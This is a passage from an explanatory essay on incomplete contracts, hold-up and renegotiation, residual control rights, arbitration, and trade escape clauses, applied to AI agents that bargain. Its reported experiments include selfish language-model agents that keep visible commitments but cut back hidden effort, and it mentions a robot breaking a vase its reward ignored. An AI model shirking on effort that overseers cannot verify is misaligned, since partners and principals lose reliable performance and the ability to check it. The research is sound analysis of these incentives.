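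Neither contract helps if the investment benefits only the partner. In the example of the adapted machine, if the two sides always split the gains from bargaining equally and have no contract, adapting raises the supplier's share from 5 to 11, a gain of 6 against a cost of 8. A fixed price of 15 that either side can enforce weakens the incentive further. Adapting then adds nothing to the supplier's revenue, because the whole improvement goes to the hospital's threat point (what it gets if renegotiation fails). Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, proved a general version of this result: if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, they can do no better than to have no contract and bargain afterwards.

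Many real investments fall between these cases. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* considers an agent who improves an asset that is worth more to the principal but could also be kept by the agent. Options protect the investment if it strengthens the agent's threat point enough to outweigh the hold-up. An AI agent's principal might therefore prefer adaptations with some resale value. If another clinic would pay 9 for the adapted machine and nothing for the standard one, the hospital would have to offer at least 9, and the supplier would gain 1 by adapting even without a contract. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, finds that contracts also generally regain some value in Che and Hausch's setting when the buyer and seller have different information.

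### How the split of bargaining power changes the result

In the original game, the hospital makes the only offer. Schmitz points out that economists have no accepted theory of which bargaining game the parties will play, and a different game can reverse the prediction.

Let *s* be the share of the machine's value that the supplier expects to get when the two bargain over the price. For example, a random draw could decide who makes the final offer, with the supplier winning with probability *s*. Without a contract, the supplier gets 22*s* − 8 if it adapts and 10*s* if it doesn't, so it adapts if 12*s* is greater than 8, or *s* is above two-thirds. An equal split is therefore not enough, but a supplier that always makes the final offer will adapt.

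The renegotiable option doesn't protect a weak supplier, and it can prevent a strong one from making an investment it would have made with no contract. The hospital would rather bargain with a weak supplier than pay 15. Once *s* is above about 0.68, the hospital expects to pay more than 15 for an adapted machine if they bargain, so it uses the option, which caps the supplier's profit from adapting at 7. A supplier that doesn't adapt still gets 10*s* from bargaining over the standard machine. When *s* is above 0.7, that is more than 7, so the supplier doesn't adapt the machine.

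The cap does less harm at a higher option price. If the supplier makes the final offer and the option price is 20, it earns 12 by adapting and 10 by not adapting, so it adapts.

Some economists have suggested fixing the bargaining procedure in the original contract. If only one side invests, the contract could give that side the right to make the final offer, and an upfront payment could compensate the other side for its weak position. This might be easier for software agents than for people, because a trading platform can enforce the order of moves. Schmitz objects that a final offer works only if both sides would walk away from a profitable trade after a refusal. If they can commit to that, it is unclear why they couldn't also commit to never renegotiating the contract. Giving one side all the bargaining power also discourages the other from making cooperative investments.

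### What people do, and contracts as reference points

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which 960 participants played the hold-up game, using the values 8, 10, 22 and 15 in euros. Without a contract, the seller invested in 41.5% of pairs, although the theory predicts that none would. The binding option raised this to 90.9%. The renegotiable option, which in theory should achieve nothing, raised it to 67.2%.

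Fairness could explain why so many people invested without a contract, since a seller may expect the buyer to feel bad about paying nothing for a machine that cost 8 to adapt. But fairness is a poor explanation for the rise from 41.5% to 67.2%, because the buyer can choose any price and faces the same payoffs in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that the price in the contract might have changed what people felt they deserved.

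That idea comes from Hart and Moore (2008). *Contracts as Reference Points* distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract, which courts can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which courts can't. A supplier might run the program every night as promised but take hours to answer the hospital's questions. In Hart and Moore's model, people are willing to honour the spirit of a contract if they get what they feel entitled to. Otherwise they hold back, which Hart and Moore call shading. Each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits, and for every dollar it falls short of that outcome, its shading costs the other party θ dollars, where θ is between 0 and 1.

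Suppose a contract permits any monthly price from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars, and the parties settle on 50,000. The hospital felt entitled to pay 40,000 and the supplier to receive 60,000, so each is disappointed by 10,000. If θ is 0.3, each costs the other 3,000 by shading, for a total loss of 6,000. Any other price in the range would produce the same total loss, because changing the price only moves disappointment from one side to the other. A contract that fixed the price at 50,000 would cause no shading, but it could not adjust if the supplier's costs rose to 55,000. In this model, flexibility therefore causes losses even when neither party has made an investment that the other could exploit.

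In the hold-up game, a seller who has signed an option at 15 may feel insulted by an offer of 1 and refuse it, even though refusing costs money. A buyer who expects this will offer more, and a seller who expects a better offer may invest.

Experiments by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder give this account some support. *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011) found significantly more shading under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* reports a later experiment in which the effect survived when the parties could revise their contracts. But *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* found that a contract did not serve as a reference point when its terms had not come from a competitive market. Hart and Moore also assume fairly competitive conditions at the start. This makes the explanation of Hoppe and Schmitz's results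 less secure, because the experimenters set the same price of 15 for every pair.

### What language-model agents do

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, gave the same game to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the main games, Opus played each role against Sol, and Sol also played against itself. The researchers told each agent the full rules and whom it represented, and instructed it to maximise that principal's profit. They wrote 96 scenarios about different businesses, such as an aquarium buying a water-treatment unit, and played each under five arrangements with all three pairings, making 1,440 games. Half the scenarios used the original numbers and half used numbers three times as large.

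The fifth arrangement was the no-contract game with one extra sentence, which mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted price that bound nobody.

| | Theory predicts investment? | People who invested | Opus and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Non-binding reference price | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | No | 23.4% | 0%; no buyer signed |
| Binding option | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
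| Renegotiable option | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The percentages for people and agents come from separate experiments with different instructions and incentives, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points among people and had no effect on these agents.

No seller in the main games adapted without a binding option, so Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would offer one that had. None offered more than 1 for an adapted unit worth 22. The researchers also told new seller agents that the sellers had already paid for the adaptation and now faced an offer of either 1 or 4. All 768 sellers accepted, with or without an option contract, and showed no sign of the resentment that might protect a human investor.

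Buyers that continued their own earlier conversations were a little less strict. Opus offered at least 8 for an adapted unit in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. If the contract price of 15 had worked as a reference point, it should have made buyers more generous, but these buyers made generous offers less often with the contract than without it. On average, adapting would have raised the offer by at most 1.43, far below its cost.

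An agent that trusts such a buyer loses money. When DeepSeek played against Sol, one DeepSeek seller adapted without a contract because it expected the buyer to pay the full 22. Sol offered 1, and the seller accepted and lost 7.

Removing the instruction to maximise profit made no difference to investment. Yao and colleagues also rewrote the rules in plain language without payoff formulas, removed the sentence saying the deal was one-off, stopped asking for written reasons and had the agents act through software tools. Across these variants and the main games, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to adapt without a binding option, and only two did, whereas every seller with a binding option adapted.

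The human pattern appeared faintly in one variant, in which the researchers did not ask for a written reason. Opus sellers rejected 21 of 65 offers of 0 under the renegotiable option but only 2 of 96 without a contract. However, a seller loses nothing by rejecting 0, and a buyer can avoid the rejection by offering 1. Sol sellers accepted every offer of 0.

The hold-up problem is a standard topic in economics, so the agents could have been recalling that binding options protect investment without doing the calculation. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the option price so that adapting would lose money even though the option was binding. In one game, adapting cost 8 and raised the unit's value from 14 to 42, with an option price of 10. The buyer would buy even a standard unit at 10, so the seller had nothing to gain by adapting. In another, the values were 17 and 63, the option price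 was 21 and adapting cost 30. Adapting would win the sale but lose the seller 9. In a third kind of game, the option price was above even the adapted value, so the buyer would never use the option.

Of the 185 sellers that reached the decision in these games, 184 did not adapt. The exception, an Opus seller, assumed that the parties would renegotiate the price, although the contract ruled that out. The overall result is strong evidence that the sellers were not following a memorised rule such as "invest whenever the option is binding".

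The researchers also let the seller make the final offer. Without a contract, every seller then adapted, asked for 21 or 22, and got it. Under the renegotiable option at 15, every seller kept the standard unit and sold it for 9 or 10, as the calculation predicts for a supplier with all the bargaining power. The agents in the original game therefore refused to invest because of who set the price. The contract, which had helped sellers with weak bargaining power in the laboratory, hurt the sellers here, whose bargaining power was strong.

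### What the game leaves out

These agents met once, and each game allowed only one offer, with no free discussion, counteroffers or chance to punish a buyer in a later deal. Removing the sentence about a one-off deal did not test repeated trade, because the game still ended after one sale. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* (Itoh and Morita, 2011) shows that a simple fixed-price contract can be valuable in repeated trade even when the investment benefits the partner. A supplier that expects years of business from a hospital could punish an offer of 1 in later deals.

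Longer bargaining alone might not make adapting worthwhile for the supplier. If a series of counteroffers led to an equal split, the supplier would still get only 11 − 8 = 3 by adapting, compared with 5 by not adapting. If adapting cost 5 instead of 8, the same split would give the supplier 11 − 5 = 6. The results for the original numbers therefore don't show what agents would do with a cheaper investment and a fairer procedure.

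The game also contains no unforeseen contingency. The adaptation is unverifiable, but both agents know from the start that it might happen and exactly what it would be worth. Nothing happens that would make the original price of 15 unsuitable. The experiment can therefore measure how much renegotiation harms investment, but not how much it could help when circumstances change unexpectedly.

Suppose we change the game so that, after the supplier adapts the machine, engineers discover a fault that makes it worth 12 to the hospital instead of 22. Under the binding option, the hospital won't pay 15, and the two sides aren't allowed to agree on a lower price, so the machine goes unused and the supplier loses its 8. If the supplier could name a new price, it would ask for 12, the hospital would get its machine, and the two sides would gain 12 − 8 = 4 between them.

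If such a fault has probability *q*, the binding option leaves the two sides with 14 − 22*q* on average. The renegotiable option, with the hospital making the final offer, leaves them with 10, because the supplier never adapts and the fault affects only adapted machines. The binding option is therefore better if *q* is below about 18%. If there is no option and the supplier makes the final offer, the two sides get 14 − 10*q* on average, provided the supplier adapts. This is more than they get under the binding option for any positive *q*, and more than under the renegotiable option if *q* is below 40%.

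An agent that has never conceived of the fault would sign the binding option as if *q* were zero, and the supplier would invest with confidence because a fault that nobody has imagined can't discourage it. The binding option causes a loss only if the fault appears. A contract could try to avoid that loss by keeping the price at 15 in ordinary circumstances and allowing a new price after such a discovery, but the hospital would then have a reason to exaggerate every fault it found, and someone would have to decide which discoveries counted.

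## Who decides when the agreement is silent

If a fault appears that the contract doesn't mention, someone has to decide what happens to the machine and its price. The parties can agree in advance on who will decide, even without knowing what the decision will be about. Unlike in renegotiation, they don't both have to consent to the outcome.

### Residual control rights

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. The hospital's claim to 100 processors every night is a specific right. Whoever holds the residual rights decides how the processors are used at other times and in situations the contract omits. Listing every use is costly, so it may be better for one party to buy all the residual rights. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this purchase.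 Since residual rights don't have to be listed, they extend to events nobody has imagined.

When one party gains these rights, the other loses them, and this changes how much each will invest. Suppose the contract doesn't mention daytime use of the processors. The supplier can spend 6,000 dollars on software that would earn 10,000 from daytime use. The hospital can spend 6,000 on a daytime research program that would earn 8,000, and the processors have room for both. No court can verify either investment, so the contract can't require them.

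If the supplier controls the daytime hours, it can run its software without asking anyone and keep all the earnings. The hospital needs the supplier's permission to run its program then, and if they split the program's earnings equally, the hospital gets 4,000, less than it spent. Giving the hospital control reverses their positions. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Who controls the daytime hours | Supplier's profit from investing | Hospital's profit from investing | Who invests | Joint gain |
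|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Supplier only | 4 |
| Hospital | 5 − 6 = −1 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Hospital only | 2 |

Both investments together would gain 6,000. Supplier control is the better of the two arrangements, but it still loses the 2,000 that the hospital's program would have added.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the general rule as giving control to the party whose uncontracted decisions have more effect on joint profit. The right choice depends on how much control changes those decisions. If the hospital's program earned 14,000, half of that would repay its cost, so the hospital would invest even without control. The supplier would still invest only with control. The joint gain would then be 12,000 under supplier control and only 8,000 under hospital control, even though the hospital's program earns more.

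When the leak appears in May, a supplier with residual rights could move the program to isolated processors the same day. It could also use those rights to benefit itself in ways that hurt the hospital, and it would have no financial reason to consider harm to patients beyond the claims it expects to pay.

The right to decide is also of little use to a party that knows too little to exercise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by Aghion and Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to make a choice, from real authority, the ability to carry it out. An agent has less reason to investigate if it expects a well-informed principal to overrule it. A principal can therefore sometimes encourage its agent to learn more by staying uninformed itself, because its promise not to intervene is then credible.

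### Arbitrators and default rules

The parties could instead give the decision to an outsider with no stake in it. An arbitrator who decides in May can use facts that neither agent had in January. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, recommends this for agreements that must survive large changes caused by AI. The parties set standards for the later decision now and agree to be bound by it. O'Keefe distinguishes uncertainty about known possibilities from "indeterminacy", which means not knowing what the possibilities are, as when someone rolls a die without knowing how many sides it has. An arbitrator can help with both, because the arbitrator decides after learning what happened.

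The arbitrator still needs a default rule, one that applies unless the parties have chosen another. Posner and Rosenfield, whose work O'Keefe summarises, would place the loss on the "superior risk bearer", the party better able to prevent the event or insure against it. In one of their cases, an inventor under contract to a machinery company died, and the estate sued. The court ended the contract, and Posner and Rosenfield approve because an employee can estimate their own life expectancy at least as well as the employer can, and can buy life insurance.

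In the hospital's case, the supplier runs the processors and could probably have tested them more cheaply than the hospital, so the rule would place the loss on the supplier. But nobody tests for a fault they haven't thought of, so the rule can't encourage that test. At most it encourages general precautions, such as keeping customers' programs apart or buying broad insurance.

Arbitrators also have trouble with facts they can't verify. O'Keefe quotes an example from Richard Craswell in which the ideal rule would excuse a seller whenever its costs rise by more than 127%. A court can't apply that rule reliably if it can't measure the seller's costs accurately.

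### How courts treat changed circumstances

Courts have default rules for drastic changes. Under the American doctrine of impracticability, a party no longer has to perform if an event it did not cause makes performance impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that the event would not happen. The party must first make reasonable efforts to overcome the obstacle. O'Keefe takes examples from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. A shipowner does not have to sail to a port where rebels have unexpectedly threatened to sink arriving ships. But a shipowner whose route grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles because the Suez Canal has closed must still deliver at the agreed price.

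The doctrine of frustration applies when a party could still perform but an unexpected event has destroyed its main purpose in making the contract. A hotel owner who pays a country club 1,000 dollars a month to admit hotel guests can stop paying if the hotel burns down through no fault of the owner. But a tenant who runs a petrol station can't stop paying rent just because new traffic rules make the business unprofitable.

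Under these doctrines, a court would probably treat the leak differently from the rise in processor prices. A change in market prices is usually no excuse. A court might excuse the supplier from running a program that endangers patients' privacy, just as it would excuse the shipowner from a voyage that endangers the crew, but the supplier would first have to look for a reasonable alternative, such as isolated processors. If the supplier found none, the court would end the supplier's duty, which would leave the hospital without a service. The two agents would still have to negotiate the improved contract for 60 processors at 35,000 dollars themselves.

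Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains a similar rule. A state may leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. A state can't use the rule if the treaty sets a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change. A legal scholar quoted by O'Keefe found no court case in which the rule had succeeded. A state with a good reason to leave therefore can't rely on the rule, though this also keeps treaties dependable for the state's partners.

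### Guiding principles in the contract

*Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) proposes writing six principles into the contract to guide the parties when something unexpected happens: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Its model builds on Hart and Moore's idea of shading, in which a disappointed party performs grudgingly.

Suppose a health authority pays a group of doctors a fixed budget, and their workload then rises. The authority could hire extra staff at a cost of 8, which would save the doctors 16, or it could make only part of this concession. Without the principles, each side considers only its own payoff. The authority concedes nothing, but the doctors feel entitled to the whole concession. If the doctors' shading harms the authority by 0.3 for each unit of their disappointment, the authority loses 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. The two sides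 also miss a joint gain of 16 − 8 = 8, so the total loss is 12.8.

Frydlinger and Hart assume that the principles make each side give some weight *w* to the other's payoff when judging what is reasonable. In one version of the model, each side wants to maximise

(1 − *w*)√(own gain) + *w*√(other side's gain),

where each side's gain is measured from its own worst outcome. If the authority makes a fraction *g* of the concession, its gain is 8(1 − *g*) and the doctors' gain is 16*g*. With *w* equal to 1/3, the authority thinks it should concede 1/3, and the doctors think it should concede 8/9. The authority concedes 1/3, so the doctors are disappointed by 5/9 of 16, and their shading costs about 2.7. The missed gain falls to 2/3 of 8, or about 5.3. The total loss is now 8 instead of 12.8.

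The model assumes that written principles raise *w*, so the evidence has to come from practice. Frydlinger and Hart's main case is the Vancouver Island Health Authority in Canada, which hired a group of doctors in 2008 to care for hospital patients. The group's workload grew as family doctors withdrew from hospital work, but the authority did not increase the group's hours. Some doctors eventually refused to take responsibility for admitting emergency patients, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some doctors' hospital privileges.

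The two sides signed a contract with guiding principles in 2018. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, patient numbers fell by 60%, but the remaining patients were sicker. The contract had no terms for a pandemic. Using the principles, the doctors accepted fewer hours, and therefore less pay, and found a schedule that kept everyone employed.

This is encouraging evidence about an event the contract had not covered, but it comes from interviews about a small number of deals. The new contracts also introduced regular meetings and other changes that could explain the improvement. Frydlinger helped develop the method, though he took no part in these deals. Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge that a dishonest party could use a vague principle to threaten a lawsuit and extract a concession.

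The method may do less for AI agents that only maximise profit. Frydlinger and Hart show that two rational, self-interested parties in their model could renegotiate. The doctors would pay the authority between 8 and 16 for the full concession, and no value would be lost. Frydlinger and Hart rule this out because people resent paying for what they feel they are owed. The sellers in Yao and colleagues' experiment showed no such resentment, so agents like them may have no shading to reduce. Written principles would affect these agents only if they changed the agents' goals.

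### The idea reaches AI research

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought this concern with norms into AI research. They discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because people read contracts as including implied terms. The worker would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed after breaking it.

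Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult norms outside their instructions. A fixed list of norms would be as incomplete as the contract. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgent medical equipment, but wrong again if the patients considered the vase sacred. The system would have to predict which actions the community would punish in that situation, and count that punishment against those actions. They leave open whether robots will also need special courts to settle unclear cases.

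### A theorem about what contracts can't do

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that better rules can't fully replace good values in the agents. Their model has a finite set Ω of possible states of the world, each with a known positive probability. A contract divides these states into groups called cells. An enforcer can tell which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish between states within that cell. For the hospital, one cell might contain both "leak" and "no leak".

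Let *A*\*(ω) be the set of action combinations with the highest total payoff in state ω. A cell *P* is incontractible if no combination is best in all of its states:

⋂ *A*\*(ω) = ∅, taken over all ω in *P*.

The hospital's cell is incontractible because shared processors are best without a leak and isolated ones are best with it.

A mechanism *M* is any set of fines, payments and restrictions that does not distinguish between states in the same cell. Let *W*\*(ω) be the highest possible total payoff, and let *W*(*M*, ω) be the total in the best Nash equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under *M*. Huang and colleagues define the "cooperation gap" as the average difference:

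Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*(*M*, ω)].

Their Theorem 6 states that Δ(*M*) is positive for every mechanism *M*. The loss is also at least η for every mechanism, by Corollary 7, where η is a single positive number.

### How much the theorem assumes

The proof of Theorem 6 relies on Property 5, an assumption that already contains nearly all of the conclusion. Under Property 5, every mechanism has a positive probability of reaching a state in which no best combination is a Nash equilibrium. Agents must lose something in such a state, and they can never do better than the maximum in other states, so their average loss is positive.

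The existence of an incontractible cell doesn't imply Property 5. Suppose two agents share a data store that has either a software fault or a disk fault. Both agents can see which fault it is, but a court can't. Each agent can patch the software, replace a disk or do nothing. Either repair benefits the other agent by 3. An agent loses 1 by making the repair that matches the fault and 2 by making the other. Without a contract, both agents do nothing.

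The best repair depends on the fault, so the cell is incontractible. But if the court can see whether an agent made a repair, a fine of 3 for doing nothing reduces the loss to zero. Each agent then chooses the cheaper repair, which is always the right one. The contract doesn't need to identify the fault, because the agents act on what they know.

In this example, the fine is the same in both states but the agents' costs differ, which Huang and colleagues' appendix allows. Their main text is stricter and requires the entire game to be the same throughout a cell. Even then, an incontractible cell doesn't guarantee a loss, because one game can have several equilibria and Δ(*M*) uses the best one for each state.

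The appendix gives two conditions that imply Property 5 when defecting is always in an agent's own interest. In one, the enforcer's evidence looks the same whether or not an agent defects, so no fine can target defection. In the other, the enforcer can detect defection, but the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain from defecting. Both conditions are realistic for AI agents, but neither requires an unforeseen contingency. An agent can hide low effort even when everyone knows what will happen. The theorem also assumes a complete list of states with known probabilities, so it doesn't model events that nobody has imagined.

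Corollary 7 requires a further step beyond Theorem 6. If an endless series of mechanisms had losses of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, every loss would be positive but no positive η would be below them all. Huang and colleagues supply the missing step in the appendix. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest state probability, *p*, and a smallest shortfall, γ, from choosing a combination that is not best. Each mechanism fails in at least one state, so its average loss is at least *p*γ.

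This argument is valid if agents do not randomise and every mechanism leaves at least one equilibrium. If agents can randomise, an equilibrium might produce the best combination 99.9% of the time, making the average shortfall far smaller than γ. The guaranteed loss, *p*γ, can also be tiny. It is one cent if the rarest state has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the smallest shortfall is 1,000 dollars.

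### Agents that weigh others' welfare

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to build prosocial agents, which maximise *u* + λ*W*, where *u* is the agent's own payoff, *W* is the total for all players and λ is the weight on that total. In the machine swap described at the start, handing over an hour lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, whatever the other agent does. If λ is above 1, both agents therefore hand over their hours without a court or a fine.

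They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a large enough λ makes the best combination an equilibrium in every state. But the agents must have the information to identify that combination, which is reasonable to assume if both can see a leak that a court can't verify, and much less reasonable if neither understands what has happened. People outside the game, such as the hospital's patients, count only if the designers include them in the total.

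### Experiments with prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues tested five language models in 27,000 one-off games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too. In the harder versions, each agent also chose between high and low effort, and this choice was hidden from the contract. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no such instruction. The agents had no contract, an unenforced written one, or one that another model turned into code for a computer to enforce. The table shows how often the two agents reached the highest total payoff in the hidden-effort games.

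| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced contract | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag Hunt, no contract | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced contract | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag Hunt, enforced contract | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

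Under enforced contracts, selfish agents usually took the cooperative action, which could be observed, but often cut back on hidden effort. When there was no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank to 16 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. This supports the argument about unverifiable actions. However, the percentages overstate some losses because a near miss counts as a failure. In the Stag Hunt, selfish agents with enforced contracts still earned 87% as much as prosocial agents without contracts, compared with 63% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

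Agents with no instruction about their goals (the middle column) usually reached the best outcome once they had a contract, even an unenforced one, which complicates the conclusion that developers must make agents prosocial. The prompt may explain this result, since an example that Huang and colleagues print tells the agents to honour their commitment. They also estimated that λ was close to zero for four of the five models, but they used games with no contract, which don't show how the models behave after making an agreement.

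The other experiment used GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. In the simpler version, the remaining stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month without depleting it. In the other version, the growth rate varies randomly. Huang and colleagues ran 900 simulations with zero to five prosocial agents.

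Averaged over all contract types, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish agents, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 30 tons whether growth was steady or random. Enforced contracts lowered it by about 28 tons when growth was steady and made no clear difference when it was random.

The enforced contracts did badly partly because the agents set catch limits far too low and rarely changed them. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each member to 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons. Agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which an enforced contract was provably inefficient. With steady growth, a limit of 10 tons each would have worked. These failures therefore came from poor drafting and a failure to revise, and they don't support the theorem.

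Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and that even one selfish agent can cause a shared resource to collapse. In the machine swap, a prosocial agent that hands over its hour to a selfish one gets 0, while the selfish agent gets 3. The benefits therefore depend on partners being able to verify an agent's character, and Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code. But in their experiments, an agent's character came from a short instruction in its prompt, which a dishonest principal could show to a partner and then delete.

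## Escape clauses in treaties

Like AI agents, governments can't verify each other's character, and no court can force a government to keep a trade agreement. They still make trade agreements, almost all of which include an escape clause, similar to one that lets a supplier suspend its service for up to 30 days. Governments almost never succeed in invoking the general treaty rule on changed circumstances, so a government that wants flexibility has to write it into the treaty.

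### How a trade safeguard works

Trade lawyers call the usual escape clause a safeguard. It lets a government restrict imports of a product, typically by raising the tariff on it (the tax on imports) above the level the government promised. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main global trade rules, and its *Agreement on Safeguards* sets the conditions for using a safeguard.

A government can invoke the clause when a rise in imports causes, or threatens to cause, serious injury to the domestic industry making the same kind of product. Its authorities must announce an investigation, let importers and exporters give evidence, and publish a report. They may not blame imports for harm that something else caused. If delay would do damage that is hard to repair, the government can act at once for up to 200 days, but it should refund the extra tariffs if the investigation doesn't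 confirm the injury. The European Commission announced an emergency measure of this kind in September 2026 (*Commission imposes provisional safeguard measures on imports of grain-oriented electrical steel*, 2026).

A safeguard may last four years, or eight if the authorities find that the industry still needs it and is adjusting. If the government expects it to last more than a year, it must loosen the restriction at regular intervals. It should also offer the exporting countries compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may withdraw concessions of equal value. But they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules. When the safeguard ends, the government returns to its original promise. It generally can't use another safeguard on the same product for as long as the first one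 lasted, or two years if that is longer.

The trigger specifies an effect, a surge in imports, but not its cause, which could be a new technology or a distant war. A safeguard can therefore cover events that nobody imagined when the governments signed, but only if the harm takes the form of rising imports.

### What an escape should cost

Rosendorff and Milner asked how much a government should have to give up when it uses such a clause. In the model of Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, two governments face a Prisoner's Dilemma in every period. Before the first period, they agree on a cost of escape, *k*. Each period then has three steps:

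1. Each government learns how hard its own firms are pressing for protection. This pressure is random, and it determines *B*, the government's gain from raising its tariff now. Neither government sees the other's pressure.
2. Both choose at the same time whether to keep the promise, escape and pay *k*, or breach.
3. If nobody has breached, cooperation continues, and a government that escaped is in good standing again. After a breach, both governments raise their tariffs for good.

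The limit *K* is the most a government would give up to preserve future cooperation. The government keeps its promise when *B* is below both *k* and *K*. It escapes when *B* is above *k* and *k* is no greater than *K*. It breaches when *B* and *k* are both above *K*.

The machine swap described at the start illustrates this if the two agents repeat it every day. Each agent values the other's hour at 2 and its own at 1. Suppose that on one day in ten, at random, an agent has an urgent job that makes its own hour worth 10. After each day, the arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing, so an agent can always expect nine more days on average.

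If the agents never swap, each gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 a day. If they swap on ordinary days and escape on urgent ones, each receives its partner's hour nine days in ten, worth 1.8 a day on average, and keeps its own hour for urgent jobs, worth another 1.0. Subtracting the average cost of escaping leaves each with 2.8 − 0.1*k* a day.

The cost *k* of escaping must be above 1, because otherwise an agent would escape even on ordinary days. It must also be low enough that an agent with an urgent job would rather pay it than breach. Cooperation is worth 0.9 − 0.1*k* more per day than going without it, for nine more days, so the agent pays only if 9(0.9 − 0.1*k*) is at least *k*. This gives an upper limit *K* of about 4.3.

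| Cost of escape | Ordinary day | Urgent day | Each agent's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keeps its hour | Keeps its hour | 19.0 at most |
| 1.5 | Hands over its hour | Pays, then returns | 26.5 |
| 4 | Hands over its hour | Pays, then returns | 24.0 |
| 5 | Hands over its hour | Breaches, and swapping ends | 22.3 |

The best cost here is just above 1. Nobody receives the cost in Rosendorff and Milner's model, so a higher one only wastes more. If the escaping agent paid its partner instead, the payments would cancel out on average. Each agent would then expect 28 in total, and any cost between 1 and 8.1 would work.

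Rosendorff and Milner prove that two identical governments would agree on the escape cost that gives cooperation the highest value, or on *K* if that cost is above *K*. Unequal governments would disagree, since one that gives in easily to lobbies wants a lower cost. A government pays without being forced because its partner would otherwise treat the escape as a breach, so an international institution only has to confirm the payment and tell the other governments.

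Without an escape clause, the agents in the example would have to hand over even an hour worth 10. The threat of ending cooperation would make them do so only if the chance of continuing each day were above about 99%. Rosendorff and Milner also claim that, with a suitable cost, cooperation can survive however little the parties value the future. But Rosendorff and Milner count using the escape clause as cooperation. If the chance of continuing fell below about 56% in the example, the agents would refuse to pay any cost high enough to stop them from using the clause every day.

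### When only one side knows how urgent the need is

In the example, an agent doesn't have to check whether its partner's job is urgent, because a partner with an ordinary job wouldn't give up 1.5 to gain 1. Requiring a sacrifice can therefore substitute for evidence when a fact can't be verified.

Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, model an escape clause that a government can invoke without giving anything up. Suppose a treaty caps a tariff at 10% in normal times and 20% in exceptional times, and only the government knows how much political pressure it faces. Any government that wants a tariff above 10% will declare an exceptional time, so the treaty amounts to a single cap of 20%. In their model, such a clause is never better than one well-chosen cap.

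A cap has an advantage over a promise to charge an exact tariff. A government under little pressure can set its tariff below the cap, which also helps its partner. It can change its tariff within the cap without declaring or proving anything. Bagwell and Staiger find that governments do better with caps and set them higher than they would set exact tariffs.

They then add a penalty for using the escape clause, in several forms. If a government must pay its partner more for a higher tariff, patient governments can reach the most efficient tariff at every level of pressure. Another form is the WTO's bar on reuse, under which a government pays nothing today but loses an option it may need later. Suppose an agent in the machine swap that escapes can't do so again for five days. Escaping on an ordinary day gains it 1, but if the swap lasts that long, there is a 41% chance that an urgent job worth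 10 will arrive before the bar ends.

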